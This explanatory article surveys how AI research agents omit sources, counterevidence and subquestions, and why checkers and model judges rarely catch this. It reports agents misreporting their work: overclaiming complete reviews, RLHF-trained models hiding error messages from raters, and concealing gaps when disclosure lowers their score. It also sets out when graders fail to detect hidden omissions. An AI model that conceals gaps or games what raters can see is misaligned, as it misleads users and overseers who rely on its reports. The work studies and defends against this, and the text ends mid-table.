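# Errors of omission in literature reviews and research surveys written by AI agents

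## What can be missing from a research report, and where it gets lost

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, opens sources and writes a cited report over many steps. Companies usually sell such agents as "deep research". OpenAI launched its version in February 2025, and Google, Perplexity and Anthropic have their own. People use these agents for market analysis, legal questions and literature reviews, which survey the published findings on a question.

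An omission is material that a report should contain, given the question asked, but does not. An AI agent can leave out half of the evidence and still produce a report in which every sentence is true and every citation leads to a real source that supports the claim.

### The steps of a run

An agent usually works in seven steps. It interprets the question, splits it into subquestions, searches, chooses what to open, reads, writes, and describes its own coverage. It often loops among the middle steps.

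The agent's interpretation of the question matters because the agent may never check it with the user. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, the model does not ask for missing context and starts work on whatever input it gets. In the sample workflow in OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook*, another agent first rewrites the request as detailed instructions and marks any necessary dimension the user left unstated as open-ended.

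The agent then divides the request into subquestions, each of which the report must cover to answer the whole request. Some systems assign these to separate agents. In Anthropic's *Multi agent research system*, for example, a lead agent coordinates the process and delegates to subagents that work in parallel.

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can find earlier papers that would help a new research project, and it includes the prompts given to one agent. The planning prompt asks for at most six subquestions. The agent may then run up to 20 searches and read the abstracts of up to 10 papers. A reflection prompt asks which subquestions the papers found so far leave uncovered, and what to look for next. Finally, a synthesis prompt lists the papers by title and asks the model to pick at most 50. Each of these limits can cause omissions, and a paper with an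 uninformative title is unlikely to be picked in the final step.

After writing, many agents add some account of their own coverage. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes academic tools that display how many searches they ran at each stage and how many new eligible papers each stage added. These counts describe the work done, whereas a disclosure, as the term is used here, is a statement in the report of what the agent did not search, read or answer. Either can be false, and both can be checked against the transcript, the record of the agent's searches, file reads and messages during the run.

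### Sources, counterevidence and subquestions

A research report can have three kinds of omission. A missing source is a relevant study or document that the report doesn't use. Unmentioned counterevidence is a finding that weakens or contradicts the report's conclusion but that the report leaves out. A skipped subquestion is a part of the request that the report doesn't answer.

A report can cite every relevant source and still omit counterevidence, for example by citing a trial for its headline result without mentioning that the effect had vanished a year later. A report can also miss forty studies without changing its conclusion, if they all agree with the ones it cites.

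Subquestions tend to get lost early. Suppose a user asks about the benefits, costs and harms of a treatment, but the agent's plan covers only benefits and costs. No one searches for harms, and the gap can remain even if every later step is done perfectly. A subquestion can also be included in the plan but left out of the final report. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks with around 20 requirements each, reports that a fluent summary can address the broad topic while omitting the particular names, figures or dates the user requested. Some agents in the same test used current web data although the request set an earlier cutoff, so they answered for the wrong period and omitted the requested one. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which labels the individual steps of agent runs by error type, has a separate category for failing to check a constraint.

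An agent can lose counterevidence while searching or while writing. If it searches for "evidence that remote work raises productivity", it is likely to find mostly studies that support that claim. An agent that searches neutrally may read the contrary studies but leave them out because they don't fit the summary's argument. Only the second omission leaves a trace, since the transcript shows the agent opening a study that the report doesn't mention.

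A missing source can disappear at any point from the search onward, and the point of loss decides what would have helped.

### Where 45 studies go

In a hypothetical case, 60 studies are relevant to a question. The agent's search tool can reach 40 of them, and the other 20 are in databases it does not index. The agent finds 30 of the 40, opens 20 and reports 15.

| Point in the run | Relevant studies left | Lost here | What could recover them |
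|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 60 | | |
| Within reach of the search tool | 40 | 20 | Access to another database |
| Found | 30 | 10 | Different search terms, following citations |
| Opened | 20 | 10 | A larger reading budget, better ranking of results |
| Reported | 15 | 5 | Comparing the draft with the material read |

The remedies are not interchangeable. A hundred extra searches would not find any of the 20 studies the agent cannot reach, and a longer report would not recover a study it never opened. Sometimes the user or developer causes the loss in the first row before the agent starts. OpenAI requires developers to connect at least one data source (web search, remote servers or a store of uploaded files) to its deep research models, and the agent cannot search any source they leave unconnected.

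Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide the best counts from a real run of this kind in *DRBench Pro*. They generated 144 research requests from networks of linked Wikipedia articles, along with hidden checklists of the relations that a report could cover. Seven models worked with the same frozen copy of Wikipedia, the same search and open tools, and the same budget. On average, Qwen3.8 Max made about 10 searches per request, which returned 74 distinct pages, made 30 calls to open a page, and put 18.5 valid citation markers in its report. Gemma 4 31B made about 11 searches, which returned 55 pages, made 9 calls to open a page, and put 8 markers in its report.

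Those counts show how much the material was narrowed, but they do not measure omission, since many of the unopened pages were presumably useless. To measure it, Huang and colleagues took 24 of the requests and graded the retrieved material against the same checklist as the finished report. Of the checklist items that the retrieved material fully covered, 47.0% were no longer fully covered in the report. Partial coverage counted as none, so some of these items were shortened rather than dropped. Items furthest from the central topic lost full coverage most often. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88.1% of the items one link away from the topic and 45.8% of those three links away.

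Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved slightly broader material than Qwen3.8 Max but wrote narrower reports. On a breadth score, which measures how well a text covers the main directions of a topic, its retrieved material scored 52.9 against 49.4 for Qwen3.8 Max, while its reports scored 33.8 against 44.4. Someone who saw only the reports would probably conclude that Qwen3.7 Plus needed better search, when it had already found slightly more and lost it in the writing.

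In *ScholarCatalyst*, a much larger share of the loss happens at the search. *ScholarCatalyst* covers 207 computer science papers, and the wanted papers are those that the lead authors said had helped their project or could have. About half of the wanted papers never appeared in any search during an agent's run. The opening search, which used the research question as written, returned about two thirds of the wanted papers that an agent saw, and follow-up searches added few. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed the share of wanted papers in its top 20 by at most four percentage points.

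Kim and colleagues traced individual runs that show both kinds of loss. In one, an agent built on GPT-4.1 drifted in its follow-up searches toward general work on transfer learning and never found any of the four target papers, although its search engine ranked three of them in the top 30 for the original question. In another, an agent built on o3 found two of the four in its first search, ranked first and fifth, but left both out of its final list. Both models are old. Kim and colleagues chose them because their training data ends before any of the 207 papers appeared. A paper that would inspire a project is also harder to recognise than a paper on a topic, so the proportions should not be applied to literature reviews, though papers are probably lost at the same stages.

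How much is lost at each step depends heavily on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable, so each failure is counted only once. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures came from choosing a poor search direction. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the figure was about 6%, and more of the failures arose later, when the agent put its answer together. Neither benchmark tests survey writing, but the difference suggests that the usual remedy for omissions, searching more, may not work equally well on every task.

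One result supports searching more. Huang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source research system, on 24 requests. It made about 134 successful searches per request, compared with 10 for the same model in their own setup, and overall coverage was 57.1%, compared with 45.4%. But the open-source system also searched the live web instead of a copy of Wikipedia, and wrote 7,130 words where their own setup wrote 1,437, so the gain could come from the extra searches, the different sources or the longer text.

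### Recall, precision and the number nobody has

Recall, also called coverage, is the share of all relevant items that a search or a report contains. In the invented case, the agent found 30 of 60 studies, so the recall of its search is 50%. The report used 15, so its recall is 25%. No single step looks terrible, because each keeps between two thirds and three quarters of the studies that reach it, but the four steps together keep only a quarter.

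Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. If the agent's searches returned 75 documents, 30 of them relevant, the precision of the search is 40%. If the report cites 15 studies, all relevant, its precision is 100%. Raising either precision or recall often lowers the other. *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares agents' paper lists with those of expert surveys, found that newer agents raise recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowers their precision.

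A reader can work out a report's precision by opening each cited source and judging its relevance. To calculate recall, the reader also needs the total number of relevant studies, here 60, which appears in neither the report nor the transcript. The same search would have had a recall of 94% if only 32 relevant studies had existed, and 10% if there had been 300. In either case, the agent would have issued the same queries and opened the same 20 studies, and its report could have been identical word for word.

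The number of papers an agent reviewed doesn't show how many relevant papers it missed. *ScholarQuest* (2026) ran three paper-search agents on 1,111 queries and found 20 on which all three retrieved none of the correct papers. On those 20 queries, the agents looked at an average of 895, 613 and 408 candidate papers respectively. The first agent could have truthfully reported reviewing over 800 papers per query on average, even though its recall was zero.

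An agent's own results can't supply the denominator for measuring what its report omits. In the user study for *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026), a tool that files papers into a researcher's folders, participants had to name the correct folders themselves, including any the tool had not proposed. Otherwise, the study could not have counted those folders as misses. Similarly, if an agent reports using 15 of the 20 studies it read, that 75% doesn't account for another 40 relevant studies it never found.

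Researchers who measure recall use a reference set, a list of items that they treat as the complete correct answer. Kim and colleagues use the lead authors' labels and compute Recall@20, the fraction of the labelled papers that appear among a system's first 20 results. A user with a new question has no such list, since finding the relevant items is largely why they use the agent.

This also limits what an agent can disclose. The agent in the invented case could name the databases it searched, and it could say that it found ten relevant studies it did not open and read five others it did not use. It could not say that it had missed another 30, only that it does not know how many it missed.

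### Omission and selection

Every report leaves things out. Huang and colleagues reran their seven models on 24 requests with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from about 2,250 words to 1,200, and their coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. That drop isn't obviously a failure, since the model was told to be brief and had to leave something out.

A gap counts as an omission only relative to a scope, which comes from what the user asked for or what the report claims to cover. If the user asked for the main studies, the 15 in the invented case may be a very good answer, provided they include the important ones, and leaving out the other 45 is mostly selection. If the user asked for all the studies, the same 15 are only a quarter of what was requested. The agent can also widen the scope by calling its 15 studies a "comprehensive review". The other 45 then count as omissions even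 if the user asked only for the main studies, because the report claims to cover them.

Small changes in a request can greatly change what counts as an omission. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity built from requests to its own deep research product, gives examples of how the original requests were widened. In one, a question about the pay of Google's chief executive became one about Google, Meta and Apple. A report on Google alone fully answers the original question but omits two subquestions of the new version. Many real requests specify much less than either version, so the agent and user can have different scopes in mind without noticing. Unclear scope also affects measurements of omission. The agents in *DRBench Pro* never saw the checklist used to score them, so some of the material counted as lost is material that a sensible writer, given only the request, might have left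 out on purpose.

Human reviewers also choose what to include, and not always neutrally. Tay admits that when he writes a literature review for a paper, he tends to slant it toward supporting his own research question. Narrative reviews like these are allowed to be selective. Tay distinguishes them from systematic evidence synthesis, for which he does not recommend the same tools.

A request for brevity justifies leaving out redundant studies much more than it justifies leaving out counterevidence. Suppose there are 60 studies on a question, and the largest found no effect while the other 59 are small and found a positive one. A reader who asked only for the main studies and received fifteen of the small positive ones has a wrong picture of the evidence, and the request for brevity does not excuse that. Skipped subquestions are similar. A user who asked for one page on benefits, costs and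 harms will accept a single sentence on harms, or a sentence saying that the agent did not look into them, but not a report that never mentions them.

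## Theory: why omissions escape checking and why agents may not disclose them

### Checking a claim and checking for a gap

Suppose a checker receives the report from the invented case, with 30 claims, each citing one of its 15 studies. The checker knows what to check and where to look, and tests each claim by opening the cited study and looking for the passage that supports it. At five minutes a claim, this takes two and a half hours, and the checker knows when the job is done. A checker with less time can pick ten claims at random and estimate the error rate from those.

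The 45 missing studies offer no such starting point, because no sentence in the report refers to them. To find them, the checker needs a list of relevant studies compiled independently of the report. If nobody has one, the checker must make it by repeating the search. Suppose searches wide enough to catch all 60 studies return 1,200 records. At one minute per title and abstract, screening takes 20 hours, eight times as long as checking the claims, and that does not include reading any of the studies.

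These timings are invented, and a good search tool would shorten the work, but two differences would remain. A checker who has found 20 missing studies can't tell whether there are ten more or a hundred, so the job has no obvious end. The checker also can't get a quick estimate by randomly sampling the missing studies, because there is no list of them to sample from.

Citations therefore make precision easy to check but barely help a reader check recall. A reader who tests several citations and finds them all sound has good reason to trust what the agent wrote. Those citations are no evidence about what the agent left out, though the reader may be tempted to trust its omissions as well.

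Omissions are hard to check only because the checker has no list of what the report should cover. With a list, the checker can look for each item in the report, which is often easier than verifying a claim. Such lists exist more often than the argument so far suggests, because a user's request is already a list of subquestions. If a user asks for benefits, costs and harms, anyone can see within a minute that a report has nothing on harms.

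The transcript lists the material that the agent saw. A patient checker could use it to find the 15 studies that the agent in the invented case found but did not report, though someone would still have to judge which of the unopened records were relevant. The transcript would not help the checker find the 30 studies that the agent never found.

A checker who opens a cited study to verify a claim may come across contrary findings that the report omitted. If the contrary findings are only in a study that the agent never retrieved, no citation in the report leads to them.

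A presence check also depends on how complete its list is. A checker who knows of 40 of the 60 studies, including the 15 in the report, will find 25 omissions, miss another 20, and estimate the report's recall at 38% when it is 25%. Whether a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) does even this simpler check reliably is an empirical question.

### When silence should count as bad news

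Economists have an argument that would make much of this checking unnecessary. If readers know that a writer has some information and see that the writer left it out, they should assume the worst about it. A writer who expects this will leave nothing out.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may stay silent or be vague, and buyers know that the seller knows it. If all numbers are equally common and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average of 50 apples, every seller with more than 50 gains by printing the number. The boxes left unlabelled then hold 0 to 50 apples and average 25, so sellers with more than 25 gain by labelling theirs. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled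 box is empty. Buyers will also read a vague label such as "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a version of this result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. In equilibrium, the buyer's beliefs fit the salesman's actual behaviour, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the buyer ends up with the same estimate that the full data would have given.

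If this held for research agents, a reader of a drug report that didn't mention harms would conclude that the agent had found serious ones, so the agent would do better to report whatever it had found.

Grossman's buyers, however, know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, whereas a reader of a research report does not know what the agent found. An agent that found harms and left them out can produce the same report as one that never searched for them. Milgrom recognised this problem. His proof requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a salesman whose number of data points the buyer can't verify, but did not pursue the idea.

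*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a related case in which a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and says nothing about low quality. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a low result or an inconclusive one, so some information always stays hidden.

The effect can be large. Suppose 50 of 100 products are good, and a test is inconclusive for 10 good ones and 10 bad ones. Sellers announce the other 40 good products and stay silent about the remaining 60, of which 10 are good. A product whose seller stays silent then has a one in six chance of being good, whereas Grossman's buyers would assume zero. If the test is inconclusive for 80 products, again split evenly between good and bad, the chance rises to 44%, close to the 50% that a buyer would assume with no information. So the worse agents are known to be at searching,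 the less a reader can infer from a gap in a report, and the less an agent loses by hiding one.

Grossman's seller also can't lie, because anyone can open the box and count. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. An agent's claim to have written a comprehensive review is much like the doctor's. "I searched two databases and opened 20 studies" is more like the diamond's weight, provided the reader has the transcript. Agents do give false accounts of their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), when coding agents had skipped files they were asked to review, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap 80.4% of the time.

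The theory also fails when length is limited. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. The buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst item reported. If an agent opened 20 studies and reported 15, a reader reasoning this way would assume that the other five support the conclusion no more strongly than the weakest of the 15. The selection does not mislead a reader who knows how many studies the agent opened and how it chose among them, but readers of a research report usually know neither.

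A laboratory game can come much closer to the theory's assumptions, but people still don't fully behave as it predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

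Readers of research reports seldom get such feedback, since finding out what a report missed takes the same search they wanted to avoid. They also have less reason for suspicion than a receiver in the game, because an agent may have found nothing. The size of the effect in a game is a poor guide to its size in research reports, but the direction is probably the same.

### What an agent gains by hiding a gap

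In Grossman's account, sellers disclose because something after the sale rewards them according to their true quality. An agent in training or evaluation instead gets a score that depends on what the grader can see.

Suppose an agent knows of a gap in its work, such as a database that it did not search. If it discloses the gap, its score falls by *d*. If it conceals the gap, the grader discovers this with probability *p* and deducts *c*, so the score falls by *p* × *c* on average. Disclosure gives a higher expected score only when *d* < *p* × *c*, or *p* > *d*/*c*. With scores from 0 to 1, *d* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, *p* must exceed 0.2. If the grader catches one concealed gap in ten, concealment lowers the score by 0.05 on average, half the deduction for disclosure.

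*p* varies so much between kinds of gap because each kind takes a different check to find. For a skipped subquestion, *p* is close to 1 if the grader compares the report with the request. For the five studies that the agent read but did not use, *p* depends on whether the grader has the transcript and reads it. For studies in a database that the agent never searched, *p* may be little more than the rate at which graders repeat the search. If they do that for one report in twenty, *p* is 0.05 and the penalty would have to exceed 2, but the maximum score is 1. Since a penalty can't take away more than the whole score, no penalty is enough when *p* is below *d*.

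Checking a report against a short list of studies can raise *p* with little effort, but how much depends on which studies are listed. Suppose the grader has a seed set of three studies known in advance to be relevant. If the three were drawn at random from the 60, a report containing 15 of the 60 would lack at least one of them 99% of the time. But the studies a grader knows are usually famous ones, which agents also tend to find. If the agent includes each of the three with 95% probability, independently of the others, the check exposes a gap only 14% of the time, and under the numbers above the agent still does better by not disclosing its omissions.

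Graders could instead stop penalizing disclosure. If *d* = 0, disclosure is the better choice whenever there is any chance of discovery. However, an agent could then do less work and admit it, or attach the same sentence about possible gaps to every report. A grader would want to penalize the skipped work and not the admission, but a grader without a list sees only the gaps that agents admit. Any penalty for incomplete work therefore falls on the agents that disclose.

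The inequality applies only to gaps the agent could know about, so no reward would get the agent in the invented case to name the studies it never saw.

### Training on what raters can see

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

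Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF favours when raters see only part of what a model did. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened from this partial view and tends to prefer the output that is more valuable according to that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater.

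Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average value as the rater estimates it. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the behavior that looks best to the rater is not the best one. Compared with the best one, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the reduced underestimation overjustification, because the model gives up real value to make its work look good. The theorem assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation.

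Their main example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log the rater reads. If the log contains nothing about one package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. When the rater considers hiding unlikely, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched to ordinary logging exactly where the theory predicted, which depended partly on how strongly the rater suspected hiding. As in Grossman's model, withholding information stops helping once the other side assumes the worst.

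Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a package installs without any message when all goes well, and a rater who distrusts silence pushes the agent to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. In a literature review, the agent might similarly add a page of search counts and database names, mainly to look thorough.

A rater who sees a research report without its transcript is in the same position as the rater with the incomplete log. When a thorough search and a poor one produce the same text, the two reports get the same rating, so training on those ratings does not favour the thorough search.

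Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the rater's limited view in the learning procedure. In four test cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, the corrected version chose the right one three times, though they attributed one of those three to luck. The correction requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given log, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. They also mention mixing cheap ratings with some expensive ones from raters who see everything, which would raise *p* in the inequality.

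The work above uses only mathematics and small simulations with an artificial rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used language models and about 150 hours of human rating. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. Both models are very weak by 2026 standards. For each question about a passage, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A rater then had three minutes to judge the choice using the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Raters of programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

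| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

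Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely improved. Some of the misleading arguments contained invented evidence, and others quoted only the fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer. In the latter cases the raters had the full passage, including everything the model had left out, but checking for omissions still takes time, and they had only three minutes.

These results now look much weaker than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they say they do not question the general point that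 optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The theory therefore still stands, but this experiment now gives it much less support.

More recent evidence is about agents that overstate their success, which is similar to hiding gaps but not the same. Smyth and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest. Smyth and colleagues also cite Greenblatt (2026), who describes frontier agents that oversell incomplete work.

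### Silence without intent

A model can learn to leave out gaps in its work without intending to deceive anyone. If reports that admit gaps get lower scores, training makes such admissions rarer, whether or not the model represents what the reader will believe. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it, and make no claim about the model's intentions. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires only the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

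Intent may still matter for detection. One method that reads a model's internal activations had almost perfectly separated correct programs from deliberately flawed ones in a model trained to write flawed code on a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tested the method on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. They concluded that methods tested on deliberately induced deception may miss deception that arises by accident, although their model came from the training set-up that Chandna and colleagues dispute.

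Smyth and colleagues compare what an agent reports having done with what its transcript shows it did. They count a false claim to have read a file as overclaiming, whatever the reason.

Rewards are also not the only possible reason that agents don't disclose omissions. Narrative reviews written by people seldom list the databases that their authors skipped, and a model could learn that habit from its training text before any rater saw its output. The inequality predicts that agents will often hide their gaps, but their reviews would look the same if they were only copying the genre.

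## Experiments that plant omissions and test who notices

Citations don't lead a checker to missing material. To measure how badly checkers do at noticing gaps in practice, researchers remove a known item from a complete text and see whether a checker notices. They also test the checker on texts with something added or altered. A checker that catches the additions but overlooks the removals has trouble with omissions in particular, whereas one that misses both may just be careless.

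Researchers who plant an omission know what is missing, even if they don't know how many relevant items exist. However, these experiments test only the checker and don't measure how often an agent omits material on its own.

### Missing lines in poems, number sequences and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on an easy version of the task. Each model received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of code changes from GitHub. A program that compares the two versions line by line would find every deletion.

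Fu and colleagues asked models to list the lines missing from a document and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6, both with extended reasoning turned on. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.0.

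Fu and colleagues then had three of the models, without extended reasoning, look for inserted lines instead of deleted ones:

| Model | Poems, lines inserted | Poems, lines deleted | Code, lines inserted | Code, lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

The average gap is 56.9 points, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the models were told so in the prompt. These lines are hard to miss in a code change, and inserting plausible code would have been a fairer test.

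When Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines between zero and a half, the models did worse on documents with fewer deletions, especially poems and number sequences. They suspect that heavy deletion leaves long runs of missing lines, which a model can copy out in one go, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring could also contribute, because a model that finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists ten others gets an F1 of 84 when 100 lines are missing, but only 57 when ten are.

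Scores rose a lot when Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. They suggest that attention, the mechanism by which these models pick out relevant parts of their input, has nothing to pick out when a line is deleted, and that the marker gives it something. The gain is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where every gap is, which removes much of the work. Markers couldn't be used to check a research report, since whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

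All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher. The task is also easier than checking a report, because the checker has the complete original and only has to match exact wording.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test in medicine. AI "scribes" turn recordings of consultations into clinical notes, and developers often use a model judge to compare each note with the transcript. The paper tests whether such a judge notices when the note omits something the patient or doctor said, such as an allergy to an antibiotic.

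They first needed complete notes, so they checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of simulated consultations against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. One collection averaged 10.7 per note and the other 7.1. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones. Benchmarks that treat an expert's text as the complete answer, as *TaxoBench* does with published surveys, may have the same problem.

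Fox and colleagues therefore built their own answer key. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks audited the list. On consultations that the team had written itself, the lists that passed the audit included 646 of the 650 facts that the writers had recorded. The team then used each transcript's list to repair the clinician's note and deleted one fact from the repaired version. Deletion often failed because notes can state the same fact more than once. A panel of models accepted only 71 of the 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact.

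The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a flawed one. The flawed note is missing a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main analysis uses 495 of the pairs, including 293 with omissions.

Fox and colleagues scored judges in two ways:

- **Paired discrimination** is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.50.
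- **Single-note detection** is the share of flawed notes that the judge flags when it sees one note at a time. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes the judge also flags.

Only single-note detection corresponds to real use, where no clean twin exists.

The experiment used eight judges, all running on the same GPT-family model, that differed in three ways: whether they checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether they were asked once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the best judge gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs.

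The judges did worse on single notes. The judge that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two of the yes/no judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean notes.

Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs on a Gemini model and still found a gap between additions and omissions. The designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of them did flag about 20% of omissions in single notes, with false alarms below 4%, so whether a judge can detect any omissions depends on the model.

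### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Fox and colleagues tried rewording the prompt of a judge in commercial use, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help: paired discrimination on omissions went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions worked best of all the rewordings. It raised paired discrimination to 0.556 and single-note detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, without adding false alarms. The judge still missed three quarters of the omissions and flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

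More often, a broader instruction just made the judge flag more texts, whether or not they were faulty. In a side test on medical texts that physicians had labelled for errors, Fox and colleagues added a completeness requirement to the prompt. The judge became no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. It caught 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%.

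Asking each judge eight times and combining the answers raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average. Voting helps when a judge's errors are random, but these judges mostly repeated the same errors.

They also tried GEPA, a program that uses a judge's mistakes to rewrite the judge's prompt and keeps the rewrites that score better. In one search, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but on 47 new consultations it scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt. Another winning prompt gained 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the noise between runs.

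Fox and colleagues had all of these judges answer without extended reasoning, to reflect the budgets of real deployments. With a large reasoning budget, a plain judge improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on the omissions in the held-out consultations. Judges also got better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap between omissions and these other errors did not close. Still, anyone using a strong model with plenty of reasoning should expect better results than the headline figures.

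### Listing the facts, then checking each one

What helped most was to stop asking whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the question into many small ones:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model drops unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
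3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Each check in step 3 covers something specific that the model can look for. On the held-out consultations, a simpler version without the grading reached a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions, compared with 0.531 to 0.649 across three runs of the best ordinary judge.

When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the judge improved from 0.570 to 0.634. They attribute roughly a third of the total improvement to the list and the rest to requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

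At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts in step 4 caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cutoff on the average of the same verdicts caught only 7.6%. One missing fact in 38 barely changes an average, so clean notes scored 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. Benchmarks that grade research reports by averaging many checklist items probably hide serious single omissions in the same way.

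The second working method came from GEPA. One of its searches had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but the original limits left the judge no room to do so. Given a reasoning budget, the judge scored almost every clean note ten out of ten with the same prompt, so Fox and colleagues could flag any note that scored lower. This method costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, whereas the pipeline names the missing fact.

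The table compares the methods on the full benchmark. The last two columns are calculated for a hypothetical batch in which half of the notes have an omission.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flags | Clean notes that it flags | Flagged notes that have an omission | Unflagged notes that have an omission |
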